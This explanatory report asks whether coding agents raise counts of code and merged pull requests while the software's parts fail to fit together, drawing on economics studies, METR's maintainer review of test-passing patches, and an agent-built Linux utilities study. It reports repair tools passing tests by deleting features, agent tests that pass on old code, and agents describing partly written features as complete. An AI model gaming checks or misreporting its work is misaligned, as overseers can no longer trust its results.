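# Whether agent-written software can appear to progress while its parts fail to fit together

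## What a code change is, and what it means for software to cohere

A coding agent is an AI system that plans a change to a program, edits the files, runs commands and submits the result, with little or no step-by-step direction from a person. Such agents became common in 2025. By May 2026, Claude, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, was writing more than 80% of the new code in Anthropic's codebase (all its source code). According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer there was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

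Writing more code does not always produce more working software. Users may not want what the code does, or the company may not have released it yet. A less visible reason is that the pieces may not fit together, so the program fails even though each piece works when tried alone. The usual counts of progress can all go up while this happens. The easiest way to see why is to follow a single change through the process and note what gets counted.

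### One change, from request to release

Suppose the owner of an online shop wants customers to be able to enter a discount code at checkout. A developer adds the request to the project's task list on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and review each other's changes. An entry in this list is called an issue. The developer then assigns the issue to an agent.

According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent works in a temporary development environment, where it explores the code, edits files and runs tests. It makes its changes on a branch, a separate line of the codebase where edits don't affect anyone else's work. A session can last at most 59 minutes, and each task leads to exactly one pull request, a set of code changes submitted for review before it joins the shared codebase.

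Code can be counted as soon as it is written into a file. For agents that work inside a programmer's editor, GitHub gives managers a running total of lines added and deleted, which includes lines that nobody ever uses. Anthropic's eightfold figure is a little stricter because it covers only lines that engineers merged, or added to the shared codebase.

Next, the agent groups related edits into a commit, a labelled and reversible step in the project's history. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) use weekly commits as their main measure of a developer's output. A one-word fix and a checkout page can each be one commit, so the count depends partly on how finely the work is divided.

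The next step is the pull request, where continuous integration (CI) automatically builds and tests each change. A pass means that the program built and the existing tests succeeded. Those tests cover only what someone thought to check, and the same agent may have written them shortly before. When the agent finishes, it asks the person who assigned the issue for a review. A count of approvals includes every decision to approve, whether the reviewer read the change closely or only glanced at it.

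GitHub's *Deploying code* lists the conditions a team can set for a merge: checks must pass, reviewers must approve, and someone must resolve any conflicting edits. Busy teams can add a merge queue, which tests each pull request against the latest version of the shared code, because a change that passed earlier may fail when combined with changes merged since.

Merged pull requests are probably the most popular count. GitHub's dashboard measures "code shipped", which GitHub defines as pull requests merged per user per month. Anthropic sells its customers a similar measure, and its *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* calls pull requests an incomplete measure of developer speed but a close proxy for what teams care about, such as shipping features and fixing bugs. Code counted as "shipped" may not have reached users yet. In some projects a merge triggers delivery to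 users straight away, but in others merged changes wait until somebody packages them into a release, a version with a number and a list of what is new.

Even a release count doesn't show whether the discount code works for the customer. Demirer and colleagues went further than most by examining ratings and downloads of finished apps, but they describe these as only an indirect way to infer quality.

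### Four levels of coherence

A program is coherent when its parts build together, behave correctly together, and follow compatible rules and design. Programmers classified failures of coherence well before agents arrived. *Automatic Detection and Resolution of Software Merge Conflicts* (2021) distinguished conflicts in the text of two changes, conflicts that stop the program from compiling, and conflicts that appear only when it runs. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) uses nearly the same scheme for agents' work. These three kinds of conflict correspond to three levels of coherence: the changes merge as text, the program compiles, and it runs correctly. Shared design is a fourth level above these.

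Suppose a second agent is working on the shop the same afternoon.

1. Text: the edits combine. They fail to if both agents rewrite the same line of the checkout page.
2. Build: the combined program compiles. It fails to if one agent changes the price function so that it requires a currency, while the other adds a call that does not supply one.
3. Behaviour: the parts work correctly together. They fail to if one agent keeps a stored copy of each price for speed and the other adds a nightly price update that never clears the copy, so customers pay yesterday's price.
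4. Design: the features share one set of concepts. They fail to if one agent builds "discount codes" and the other builds "vouchers", with different rules about expiry and refunds.

Failures at the text level are hard to miss, because the version-control tool stops and reports the overlap. Xu and colleagues measured only this level, and found that about a fifth of their sampled pairs of simultaneous pull requests from the same agent conflicted.

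At the build level, the mismatch is in an interface, which is the set of names, inputs and outputs through which one part of a program uses another. In languages like Java, the compiler rejects the call with the missing currency. Languages like Python don't check such calls in advance by default, so the program starts normally and the error appears only when a customer's action runs that line. The same mistake can therefore be a build failure in one language and a behaviour failure in another.

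Automatic checks give less help with conflicts in behaviour. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (2023) gives an example modelled on a merge in Jsoup, a Java library for handling web pages. Two changes each deleted one line from the same text-cleaning routine. Untouched code lay between the deleted lines, so there was no overlap to report. The merged program compiled and ran, but it misbehaved in a way that neither change caused alone. Careful review or a strong set of tests could catch this, but according to the paper, most such conflicts might reach end users.

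An agent that gets each part exactly right avoids only some of the problem. Meng and Jackson (2025) point out in *What You See Is What It Does* that not every guarantee belongs to a single feature. A password feature can ensure by itself that only the correct password works, but the rule that only a post's author may delete it depends on the password feature, the posting feature and how they are connected. Another such rule is that deleting a post also deletes its comments. It must hold whether the author or a moderator deletes the post, and an agent that adds moderation later may not know the rule exists. A rule of this kind, which every part of a program must keep, is called an invariant.

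### Conceptual integrity

Coherence at the design level has an older name, conceptual integrity. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers in the early 1960s, drew on that experience in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to argue that conceptual integrity is the most important consideration in system design. He meant that a system should "reflect one set of design ideas", even if that means leaving out good features that do not belong with the rest. In *Mythical Man Month*, a rereading of Brooks's book, the well-known software design writer Martin Fowler (2026) calls this perhaps the book's most enduring lesson for him.

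Brooks's reason was ease of use. If every part follows the same philosophy, a user who has learned one part can guess how the next one works. A shopper who knows that a discount code works once will be confused by a voucher that works twice. Nothing has crashed and each feature does what its author intended, so it isn't obvious which one a programmer should change.

Brooks's evidence was mostly experience, including one mistake of his own. Ten architects offered to write the specifications for System/360's operating software in ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. The manager of 150 programmers offered to do it on time. Brooks gave the job to the programmers, who finished three months late, and he estimated that the resulting lack of conceptual integrity added a year to debugging. This is one manager's estimate about one project, but it suggests that disunity in a design leads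 to bugs that somebody has to track down later.

Brooks contrasted cathedrals, where disunity came from successive generations of builders, with software, where it usually came from splitting the design among many people at once. Agent-written software can have both causes of disunity. Several agents may work in parallel, and, as Ghimire and Damian (2026) emphasise in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, each starts a session with no memory of how the system is built. However, sessions of the same model share the same training and presumably many of the same habits, so they may differ less from one another than 150 programmers did.

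Teams try to make up for the agent's missing memory by writing design rules into files that it loads at the start of each session. One project's file, for example, forbids its graphical interface code from using code in a particular internal folder. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 rules of this type against the code and confirmed that 33 were already broken when they were written, usually by older code. Commits with traces of an agent broke rules somewhat more often than other commits (0.29% against 0.16%), but with only 14 new breaks in total, the difference may not be real. Much of the disunity in these projects was therefore there before the rules, and it would be a mistake to blame agents for all of it. Rules about which folder may use which are also the easy part of design to check, and they wouldn't catch the shop with both discount codes and vouchers.

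### How the counts can rise alone

Counts of lines, commits and merged pull requests rise with each change, but a program's behaviour and design depend on how the changes combine. Ten features form 45 pairs that might interact, and an eleventh adds ten more pairs. Most pairs in a well-built program don't interact, and much of the purpose of good structure is to keep them independent. But somebody has to know which pairs do interact, and the number of merged changes doesn't show which ones they are.

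The conditions for merging catch text conflicts well, build failures fairly well, and faulty behaviour only where tests cover it. For design conflicts, they depend on a reviewer remembering what the software already does, such as that the shop already has discount codes.

Parts that don't fit together can even raise the counts of pull requests and lines. Building vouchers separately takes more lines than extending the existing discount codes, and if the two clash, fixing them takes another pull request. If the team undoes the voucher change instead, GitHub creates a new pull request to reverse it. Merging the change and then its reversal adds two to the pull request count but leaves the program where it started. The line count also rises, because GitHub's total adds deletions to insertions instead of subtracting them.

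The counts are still of some use, but treating them as a measure of output requires an extra assumption. Thomas Kwa of METR, an AI evaluation group, tried to estimate from Anthropic's eightfold figure how much more its researchers were getting done. To do so, he had to assume that each line was as good and as concise as a line written before 2025 (Kwa, 2026). That might be roughly true. Anthropic defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on, and the second part of that definition is close to the design level. Its staff did not fully agree on how Claude's code compared, but many believed that it had been worse than human-written code in late 2025 and was about as good by mid-2026. Their opinions have some value because they work with the code every day, but their employer sells the agent.

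### Apparent progress

Apparent progress is a rise in measures like these without a matching growth in the set of features that work together under one design. Can coding agents produce it, and would the people responsible for the software notice? The answers could easily differ, since a clash that breaks the checkout page will bring complaints within minutes, while an outdated price could stay on the site for weeks. Showing that agents can produce apparent progress also would not establish how often they do.

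A failure counts as interference between two changes if the same test passes with either change alone but fails with both. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* builds its detection tool on this comparison. An ordinary bug, by contrast, lies inside one part. If the discount function takes 10% off twice, a test of that function alone will expose the error. Clashes of design have no equally clear test, so people have to judge them.

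Slow delivery is a separate problem from incoherence. Ten features that fit together perfectly may sit in a queue because nobody has had time to review them. On a dashboard this can look the same as incoherence, because in both cases a lot of code is written and little software is released. Demirer and colleagues found that commits rose by 180% with the full set of AI tools while releases rose by 30%, and they attribute the gap to the stages that still depend on human effort. They could observe quality only indirectly, so their figures can't establish whether the parts fit together.

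## Why code output rises faster than released software

The gap that Demirer and colleagues found between commits and releases could mean that much of the new code does not fit together, but it could also have several other explanations. Their data cover more than 100,000 GitHub developers and include Microsoft's internal records of who used which AI tools. Whether the gap is evidence of poor fit depends partly on how they measured commits and releases.

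### How the economists compared developers

Researchers have sorted AI coding tools into three generations. Autocomplete, which GitHub launched in 2022, suggests code as a developer types. Interactive agents, which spread in early 2025, edit files and run tests while the developer watches and approves the changes. Autonomous agents, which followed in May 2025, take a task and return a pull request.

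Developers often try a new tool when they are about to do a lot of work, so a simple before-and-after comparison would count work they would have done anyway as an effect of the tool. The economists therefore used a matched event study, which compares each adopter with a similar person who did not adopt. Suppose a developer first used Claude's coding agent on 10 June 2025. Her match is someone who never adopted any of the tools, opened a pull request on 10 June 2024, and had made a similar number of commits over the previous 11 weeks. The economists looked a year back because someone who appeared not to use AI in 2025 might have been using it privately. They divided each person's weekly output by that person's earlier average, and took the difference between the two results as the effect of the tool.

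The table gives the average increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting had died down. Projects are the separate codebases a developer worked on in a week.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
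| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

With interactive agents, lines of code rose by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. The economists had no matched group for autonomous agents, so they expressed the agent's output as a percentage of the developer's previous output.

The headline figures, 180% for commits and 30% for releases, are sums across each row. The 30% includes nothing for autonomous agents, because they cannot publish releases themselves and the economists could not isolate their contribution to releases that people published. Excluding autonomous agents from both figures still leaves a gap, with about 145% for commits and 30% for releases.

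### How far to trust the percentages

Each percentage is an average of individual developers' percentage changes, which gives a lot of weight to people who used to write very little. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, although together they made only 11% more commits. This strongly affects the figure for lines of code. Among the tenth of developers who had changed the fewest lines, interactive agents raised the count by about 13,000%, while among the most active tenth it fell by 3%. The gap between code output and releases is smaller in the middle of the range, but it is still there. In the fifth group from the bottom, lines rose by 220%, commits by 91% and releases by 35%.

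Agents also tend to write longer code for the same job, which raises the line count without adding features. The economists accept this as an explanation for the growth in lines and files, but point out that it cannot explain why pull requests rose more than releases. Pull requests may be getting longer too. The median pull request among customers of DX, an analytics vendor, grew from 44 to 72 lines between July 2025 and June 2026, according to the company's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*.

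The release figure is less reliable than the commit figure. It covers only the developers who already had releases in the weeks before adoption, about 2,800 of the 17,300 who adopted Claude's agent. For each week, the economists counted how many of a developer's recent projects published at least one release. A release with ten new features counts the same as one that corrects a spelling mistake, and two releases of a project in the same week count once. If teams responded to AI by putting more into each release, this measure would not show it.

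The economists ran the same comparison on Docker, a tool without AI that packages a program with everything it needs to run. Developers who adopted Docker made 23% more commits, compared with 109% more for interactive agents. Docker users' releases rose by 12%, compared with 20% for interactive agents, but the margins of error are wide enough that the true increase with agents might be no larger than with Docker. Docker may itself help people release software, so this doesn't show that agents have no effect on releases. But it suggests that agents' true effect could be well below 20%, which would widen the gap between commits and releases.

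### New apps without more use

A release on GitHub may never reach a customer, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores. Apple's store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New browser extensions in Google's Chrome store rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. Google's Android store had been in long decline, but new apps there recovered from 42,000 a month in January 2025 to about 60,000. There was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs.

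The economists added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. These totals were flat or falling in Apple's store and both of Google's. In Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

People may be ignoring the new apps because the apps are bad or because nobody can find them among so many others, and the economists say they cannot tell which from their data. Neither explanation has much to do with whether an app's parts fit together. A well-made copy of an existing to-do app would attract few users, and so would one that loses their tasks. The totals also leave out new features in existing apps, and a new part has the most to fit in with when it is added to a large existing program.

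### A model of the bottleneck

The economists explain why the gains shrink from stage to stage with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. A pull request needs commits, but it also needs somebody's time for review, coordination and design decisions. How much extra code helps depends on how well it can substitute for that time.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs shifts when their relative cost changes by 1%. At zero, the inputs are used in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, and extra frames alone are useless. At very high values, either input can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between code and human effort, so if code became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, a team would use only about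 2.5% more code per hour of effort.

A single stage with this elasticity looks like this, where Y is output, X is code and H is human effort:

Y = (0.5·X^-3 + 0.5·H^-3)^(-1/3)

The exponent comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. The equal weights of 0.5 are there only for illustration.

When X and H are both 1, Y is also 1. If the code doubles, the sum in brackets becomes 0.5 × 1/8 + 0.5 = 0.5625, and Y rises to 1.21, a gain of 21%. With ten times the code, the first term shrinks to 0.0005 and the gain is 26%. Unlimited code would also give a gain of about 26%, because the first term is already almost zero. But if the team with ten times the code then doubles its human effort, output roughly doubles, from 1.26 to about 2.51.

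The economists fitted the full model using only the autocomplete figures, because autocomplete helps only with writing lines. The best fit gave the previous stage's output a weight of about 0.75. Applied stage by stage to the 228% rise in lines, the formula predicts rises of about 54% in files (51% measured), 30% in commits (36%), 19% in pull requests (11%), 13% in projects (14%) and 9% in releases (10%). This is a good match, though the model has two adjustable numbers and only five values to reproduce.

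With these settings, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%. Interactive agents raised them by 20%, so on this model they must be doing more than supplying code. The economists think the agents also help with later stages, such as summarising changes for a reviewer. If so, the bottleneck could ease as agents take over more of the work. The developers in the study had adopted their tools by the end of 2025, and their activity data end in March 2026. Agents have improved since then, and people use them far more. GitHub recorded 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, over five times the previous year's figure (Smith, 2026, *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up*).

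The economists call their model highly stylised. It holds human effort fixed at each stage, whereas a real team could move people from writing to reviewing. A bigger limitation for the question of coherence is that the model counts all human effort alike. It treats an hour spent reading a sound change the same as an hour spent reconciling discount codes with vouchers. An elasticity of 0.25 could therefore occur whether the code fits together perfectly or needs constant repair.

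### Could the code simply be waiting?

A backlog could produce much of the gap even if all the parts fit together. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) illustrates this with Little's Law, a 1961 result about stable systems. The average time that a change spends in progress equals the number of changes in progress divided by the number finished per week. If a team finishes 10 changes a week and has 20 in progress, each takes two weeks on average. If agents let the team work on 40 at once but it still finishes 10 a week, each takes four weeks. The team looks busier, but customers get no more changes than before. If the team keeps starting more changes than it finishes, it must eventually abandon some of them or let the backlog grow without limit.

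CircleCI, which publishes the newsletter Confident Commit, sells continuous integration, so it has an interest in describing testing and integration as the problem. Its data are still useful because they cover millions of workflows (runs of a project's automatic builds and tests). CircleCI separates runs on feature branches, where people and agents work on unfinished changes, from runs on the main branch, which holds the shared version of the program.

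CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) uses data from September 2025, when the median team had 15% more feature-branch activity than a year earlier but 7% less activity on the main branch. Among the top 5% of teams, feature-branch activity rose by 85% and main-branch activity by 26%. The newsletter's figures for the third quarter of 2026 also show feature-branch activity growing faster than main-branch activity. Since the first quarter, the number of feature-branch workflows active on a typical day had increased by 40%, compared with 17% for main-branch workflows. The median main-branch workflow ran about 1.7 times a day, the same as in the second quarter.

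These counts are of automatic test runs, and the software blogger Bowley points out in *More code, less delivery* that a test run is neither a deployment to users nor a finished feature. An agent that tests its work after every small edit could raise feature-branch activity without starting more changes. The figures for the main branch are more relevant, but they do not record what a merged change contained.

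Direct evidence that changes wait for review comes from another vendor, the analytics company Faros AI. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites the company's data on 22,000 developers, which compares each customer's periods of lowest and highest AI use. The median time that a pull request spent in review was more than five times as long when AI use was highest. Some of that time could still be due to incoherence, since reviewers send back changes that clash with existing features. The total review time doesn't separate this rework from waiting.

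### Signs of misfit in later data

If misfit were a large part of the explanation, more changes should break the shared program or need undoing after they merge. CircleCI did see something like this at first. In its annual report, only 70.8% of main-branch workflows succeeded, the lowest rate in over five years. Some of those failures presumably came from conflicts between changes that had passed on their own branches, though CircleCI does not say how many. The success rate had recovered to 76.7% by July 2026 (CircleCI, 2026), and the company reported further improvement in October, but the median rate of activity on main did not change. If broken builds had been the main constraint on teams, activity should have risen as they became rarer. This is weak evidence against misfit as the main cause, and it covers only the kinds of misfit that automatic tests catch.

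*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer, and the firm came close in April 2026. The extra pull requests were larger than before and included proportionally more features and bug fixes, so the increase did not come just from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that the firm later reversed and the rate of fixes after merging both stayed flat.

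That result is evidence against a surge of obvious clashes, because the rate of reversals did not rise even though twice as many changes were merging, with many more chances for two of them to interfere. However, people reverse a change only when they notice a problem, and each reviewer's load had doubled. An outdated price or a second voucher system might not have led to a reversal for months. The study also measured merged changes, not releases, so it cannot show whether customers received twice as many working features.

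The gain at this firm was mostly in newer codebases and barely present in old ones. The firm's oldest core dates from 2012. One possible reason is that changes are harder to fit into an old program because it has more unwritten rules they can break. But old code may also have poor tests, or owners who are careful about what they accept. He and colleagues did not separate these explanations.

Other studies have also mostly found no general surge in reversals. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, describes a University of Chicago study of the coding tool Cursor in which organisations that made its agent the default merged 39% more pull requests, with no significant rise in reversals soon afterwards. The average may hide differences between agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five agents against a common baseline and found that the odds of a reversal were half the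 baseline for the best agent and 31% above it for the worst. Spotify, where monthly merged changes more than doubled, reviewed its quality and reliability controls even without a measured decline in quality, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

These studies make it unlikely that obvious clashes between parts of the software account for most of the gap between code output and releases. They don't show how often parts fail to fit together in ways that take longer to appear and are harder to notice.

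### Data that would separate the explanations

Demirer and colleagues did not measure whether the parts of the software fit together, and the human bottleneck they describe could come partly from parts that don't. Demirer told Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity* that some bottlenecks are technical and mechanical tasks that people have to do because AI is not good at them. Making the parts of a large system work together may be one such task. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites a benchmark, SaaSBench, on which agents still had difficulty setting up and integrating business systems with many components.

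Each explanation predicts something different about what happens to a change after an agent writes it.

| Explanation | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| Waiting for review | Changes sit untouched for days, then merge with few edits |
| Larger releases | Each release contains more finished features than before |
| Unneeded features | Features work in the complete program, but few customers use them |
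| Slow adoption | New apps gain users over a year or two without major repairs |
| Incoherent code | Changes pass separately but fail together, and people spend more of their time reworking merged code |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, so the most useful study would follow the same changes from the first edit to the customer. It would record when someone was working on each change and when the change was waiting, and it would rerun tests on changes separately and in combination. It would also need logs of which features customers used. A company could collect most of this from its own systems, but outsiders working from public pull requests could not, and such work is getting harder for them. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* notes that some developers now review changes inside their conversation with an agent, which leaves no record of the review in the pull request,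 and that some projects have turned pull requests off.

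## What passing tests leave unchecked

When reviewers are short of time, automated tests are often the main evidence that a change works. A test runs part of the program on inputs somebody chose and compares the result with an expected answer. In the online shop, a test might put $50 of goods in a basket, apply a 10% discount code and check that the total is $45. A test suite is a collection of tests, and it passes if every result matches the expected answer.

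The shop's test would also pass on a program that charges $45 and then refunds $50 when the customer returns the goods. Whoever wrote the test may not have thought of refunds, or may have assumed that another test covered them. Testing everything is rarely possible. A program with 20 settings that can each be on or off has over a million combinations, not counting what users might type into it.

Passing tests cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test, and only in the version of the program they ran on. Merge queues test each change again because of this second limit.

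### Passing without solving the problem

Researchers saw this problem in automatic repair tools well before coding agents existed. GenProg, a program that evolved bug fixes by trial and selection, accepted any fix that passed the test suite. According to *Merge-Bench* (2026), GenProg's fixes usually passed by deleting features or tests, or by working only for the specific inputs in the tests. Deleting a feature is an easy way to pass if no test uses it.

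Agents often write new tests along with their changes, but a new test is evidence that a change works only if its result depends on the change. An easy check is to run the test on the old code, where it should fail. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined performance fixes that agents had submitted and projects had merged. For most of these fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow code. Such tests can show that a fix didn't break something else, but they can't show that the program got faster. Someone counting pull requests that include tests would still count these as tested.

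### METR's comparison of tests and maintainers

A more direct way to find out what tests miss is to have the people who maintain the software review changes that passed. METR did this in March 2026 with SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of tasks for comparing AI models. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Each task gives an agent a description of a real issue and the code as it stood before a person fixed it. An automated grader then runs tests based on that person's fix, along with older tests for features that should still work.

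METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide what gets merged into a project. Two worked on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; one on Sphinx, a documentation generator; and one on pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The maintainers decided whether to accept each pull request or request changes, without being told whether a person or an AI had written it.

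Maintainers can be fussy or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 patches (sets of edits) that people had written and the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Maintainers scored the models on average 35 percentage points lower than the automated grader did. Adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions reduced the gap to 24 points, with a standard error of 2.7 points. METR summarises the adjusted result as roughly half of the test-passing pull requests being unfit to merge.

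Some of the rejections could have been over small points that a developer would fix in minutes, so METR tried a lower bar. A patch passed if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches were rated at least 80%. The models' scores were still only about half of their scores from the automated grader, so objections to small points do not explain much of the gap.

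The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so the difference between their gaps could reflect how strict each maintainer was as much as anything about the projects.

METR also estimated how long a task, measured in human working time, each model would complete successfully half the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the estimate was about 50 minutes when the automated grader judged success and about 8 minutes when the maintainers did. The exact figures are uncertain because most tasks in the benchmark are of similar length, but METR considers the large difference between the two estimates robust.

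### Which rejections concern coherence

Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, and the reasons bear on coherence to different degrees.

| Reason | Meaning | Bearing on coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The patch does not resolve the issue, or the solution has bugs | Usually none, because the new part is itself faulty |
| Breaks other code | The patch causes failures in unrelated code | Direct, because parts no longer work together |
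| Code quality | The code is too long, ignores the project's standards, or has similar faults | Partial, because some standards protect the shared design and others concern only style |

The reasons maintainers rejected passing patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core faults in its passing patches. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches that would previously have failed the tests passed them, but maintainers rejected them for code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly in code quality. The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected* stresses that many of the rejections were for basic functional errors, not just style.

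The 24-point gap therefore measures everything the tests missed, so it is not a rate of incoherence. A patch may fail to fix the reported bug but still fit the rest of the program well.

The study also gave the agents few chances to write code that didn't fit together. The human fixes for these tasks changed about 17 lines on average, and each agent patch went into its own copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open. Nobody merged two agents' patches or asked an agent to build on its earlier work. If mismatches between parts build up over many changes, this design would have missed most of them.

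### Limits of METR's study

Each agent had one attempt and got no feedback. A human developer would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again, and the human patches in the comparison had already been through that process. METR thinks better prompting and a chance to revise could fix many of the problems, so it does not present the gap as a limit on what the models can do.

The reviews also differed from ordinary ones. Because the code was old, the maintainers had no working continuous integration and had to judge patches by reading them, knowing only that an automated grader had passed them. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. But some maintainers may have recognised the human patches from their project's history. If that made them more likely to accept those patches, it raised the baseline and made the agents look worse.

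METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and found one issue where a valid fix had failed the tests. The patches were not a random sample, but correcting for this error rate barely changed the results.

The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. Maintainers' scores appeared to improve 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR regards this as weak evidence. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12. The data are therefore compatible with the gap between the two scores widening, staying the same or narrowing.

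No one seems to have published a repeat of the study with 2026 models. The closest is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and defined what would count as mergeable. The benchmark grades solutions with both tests and rubrics (lists of criteria for a good solution). Cognition reports that this grading accepts 81% fewer bad solutions than SWE-Bench Pro, another popular benchmark, and that even the most capable models at the time struggled.

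Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* says the current version of the benchmark gives each submission a weighted rubric score, which drops to zero if the submission fails any criterion that would block a merge, and averages the results over five runs. This comes closer to a maintainer's decision than tests alone do. But the maintainers set the criteria in advance instead of reviewing each patch blind alongside human-written ones, so the scores can't show whether the 24-point gap METR reported has changed.

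### Ten Linux programs built from their manuals

METR's tasks were small repairs to existing software. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had agents write whole programs. The agents wrote versions of ten standard Linux utilities, including `cat`, which prints files; `grep`, which searches text; `less`, which displays text a screen at a time; and `make`, which runs the commands needed to build other software. These versions ranged from about 400 lines of code to almost 20,000.

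The agents, running mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, worked from the published manuals and could not look at or run the original programs. They worked in five stages:

1. One agent turned the manual into a checklist of features and wrote tests for each item, adding publicly available tests where there were any.
2. Another designed the program and listed ambiguities in the manual for a person to settle.
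3. Agents wrote the code one checklist item at a time, running the tests and fixing failures until the full suite passed.
4. A separate agent, which had not seen the coding session, audited the program against the manual and sent it back if it found something missing.
5. Another agent looked for security flaws.

`make` had passed all the tests that the agents wrote for it and been through more than 20 rounds of auditing, which is considerably more checking than many changes get, but it could still build little beyond a simple program. The researchers discovered this by using it to build real software, including the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) in three configurations and 17 other packages, such as the databases PostgreSQL and SQLite. These builds exposed many missing and incomplete features, which took about another week to implement and debug.

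The tests for `less` also made the program look more complete than it was. It accepted eleven command-line options that had no effect, because the code stored each option but never used it. Some of the tests checked only that the program accepted an option, and 1,217 out of 1,221 tests passed. Four rounds of auditing also failed to catch the missing behaviour. The tests were supposed to be a more objective check than the agents' own reports, which sometimes described partly written features as complete.

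One fault in `less` was a missing connection between parts. Several options depended on incremental scrolling, and the design correctly included this dependency, but the agents never built the scrolling mechanism. The program contained the options and the code that read them, but the options had no effect.

### Why real use was a better test

Building the Linux kernel was stronger evidence than the test suite partly because the kernel was written independently of the agents. The agents wrote both the program and its tests from their reading of the same manual. If an agent misunderstood a feature, it could write the wrong code and a test that expected the wrong result. If it left a feature off the checklist, that feature would have neither code nor a test. The kernel's developers wrote their build instructions without knowledge of this version of `make`, so they did not share the agents' misunderstandings.

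A large build also uses many features together, whereas the checklist divided the work into single features. Shafique and colleagues observed that many important ambiguities in the manuals appeared only during implementation, including when features interacted. They also often saw a change to one feature break another that had worked. The agents generally caught and fixed these breakages if a test covered the affected behaviour.

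The study gives no breakdown of the faults in `make` between missing features and features that existed but failed in combination. It is strong evidence that an agent-written program can pass its own tests and still be of little practical use, but only some of that failure comes from parts that don't work together.

Human-written tests had gaps as well. The agents' version of `grep` lacked an option described in the manual, and neither the original project's test suite nor four audits detected the omission. Extra auditing helped, but not reliably. One audit wrongly reported a fault in how `grep` handled negative numbers, an agent changed the code in response, and the next audit reversed the change.

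The finished programs did well on a different measure, fuzzing, which feeds a program random and malformed input to look for crashes and hangs. Shafique and colleagues fuzzed both the agents' versions and the human-written originals, and found 5 distinct failures in the agents' programs and 19 in the originals. This is good evidence against the idea that agent-written code is generally fragile.

But fuzzing only detects crashes and hangs. An option that does nothing will never crash, so leaving out a feature can improve the score. The original `dash`, a program for running typed commands, crashed on an unusual combination of two features. The agents' version avoided the crash because it doesn't support that combination and reports an error instead. Their version of `tnftp`, a file-transfer program, avoided another crash but silently discards accented letters and other characters outside basic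 English text.

These results cover ten command-line programs and mainly one model, and researchers supervised the agents closely. The programs had detailed manuals and decades of history, some of which had probably appeared in the model's training data. Most new software lacks these advantages. It also lacks a ready-made test like the Linux kernel, so the whole program may not get a realistic trial until customers start to use it.

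### Tests that reject good work

Tests can also fail a good change. Suppose the request for discount codes doesn't specify a name for the new function, and the agent calls it `apply_code`. If a hidden test calls a function named `use_discount`, the change fails however well it works. Someone at a company can look at the failure and correct the test, but in a benchmark the failure lowers the agent's score.

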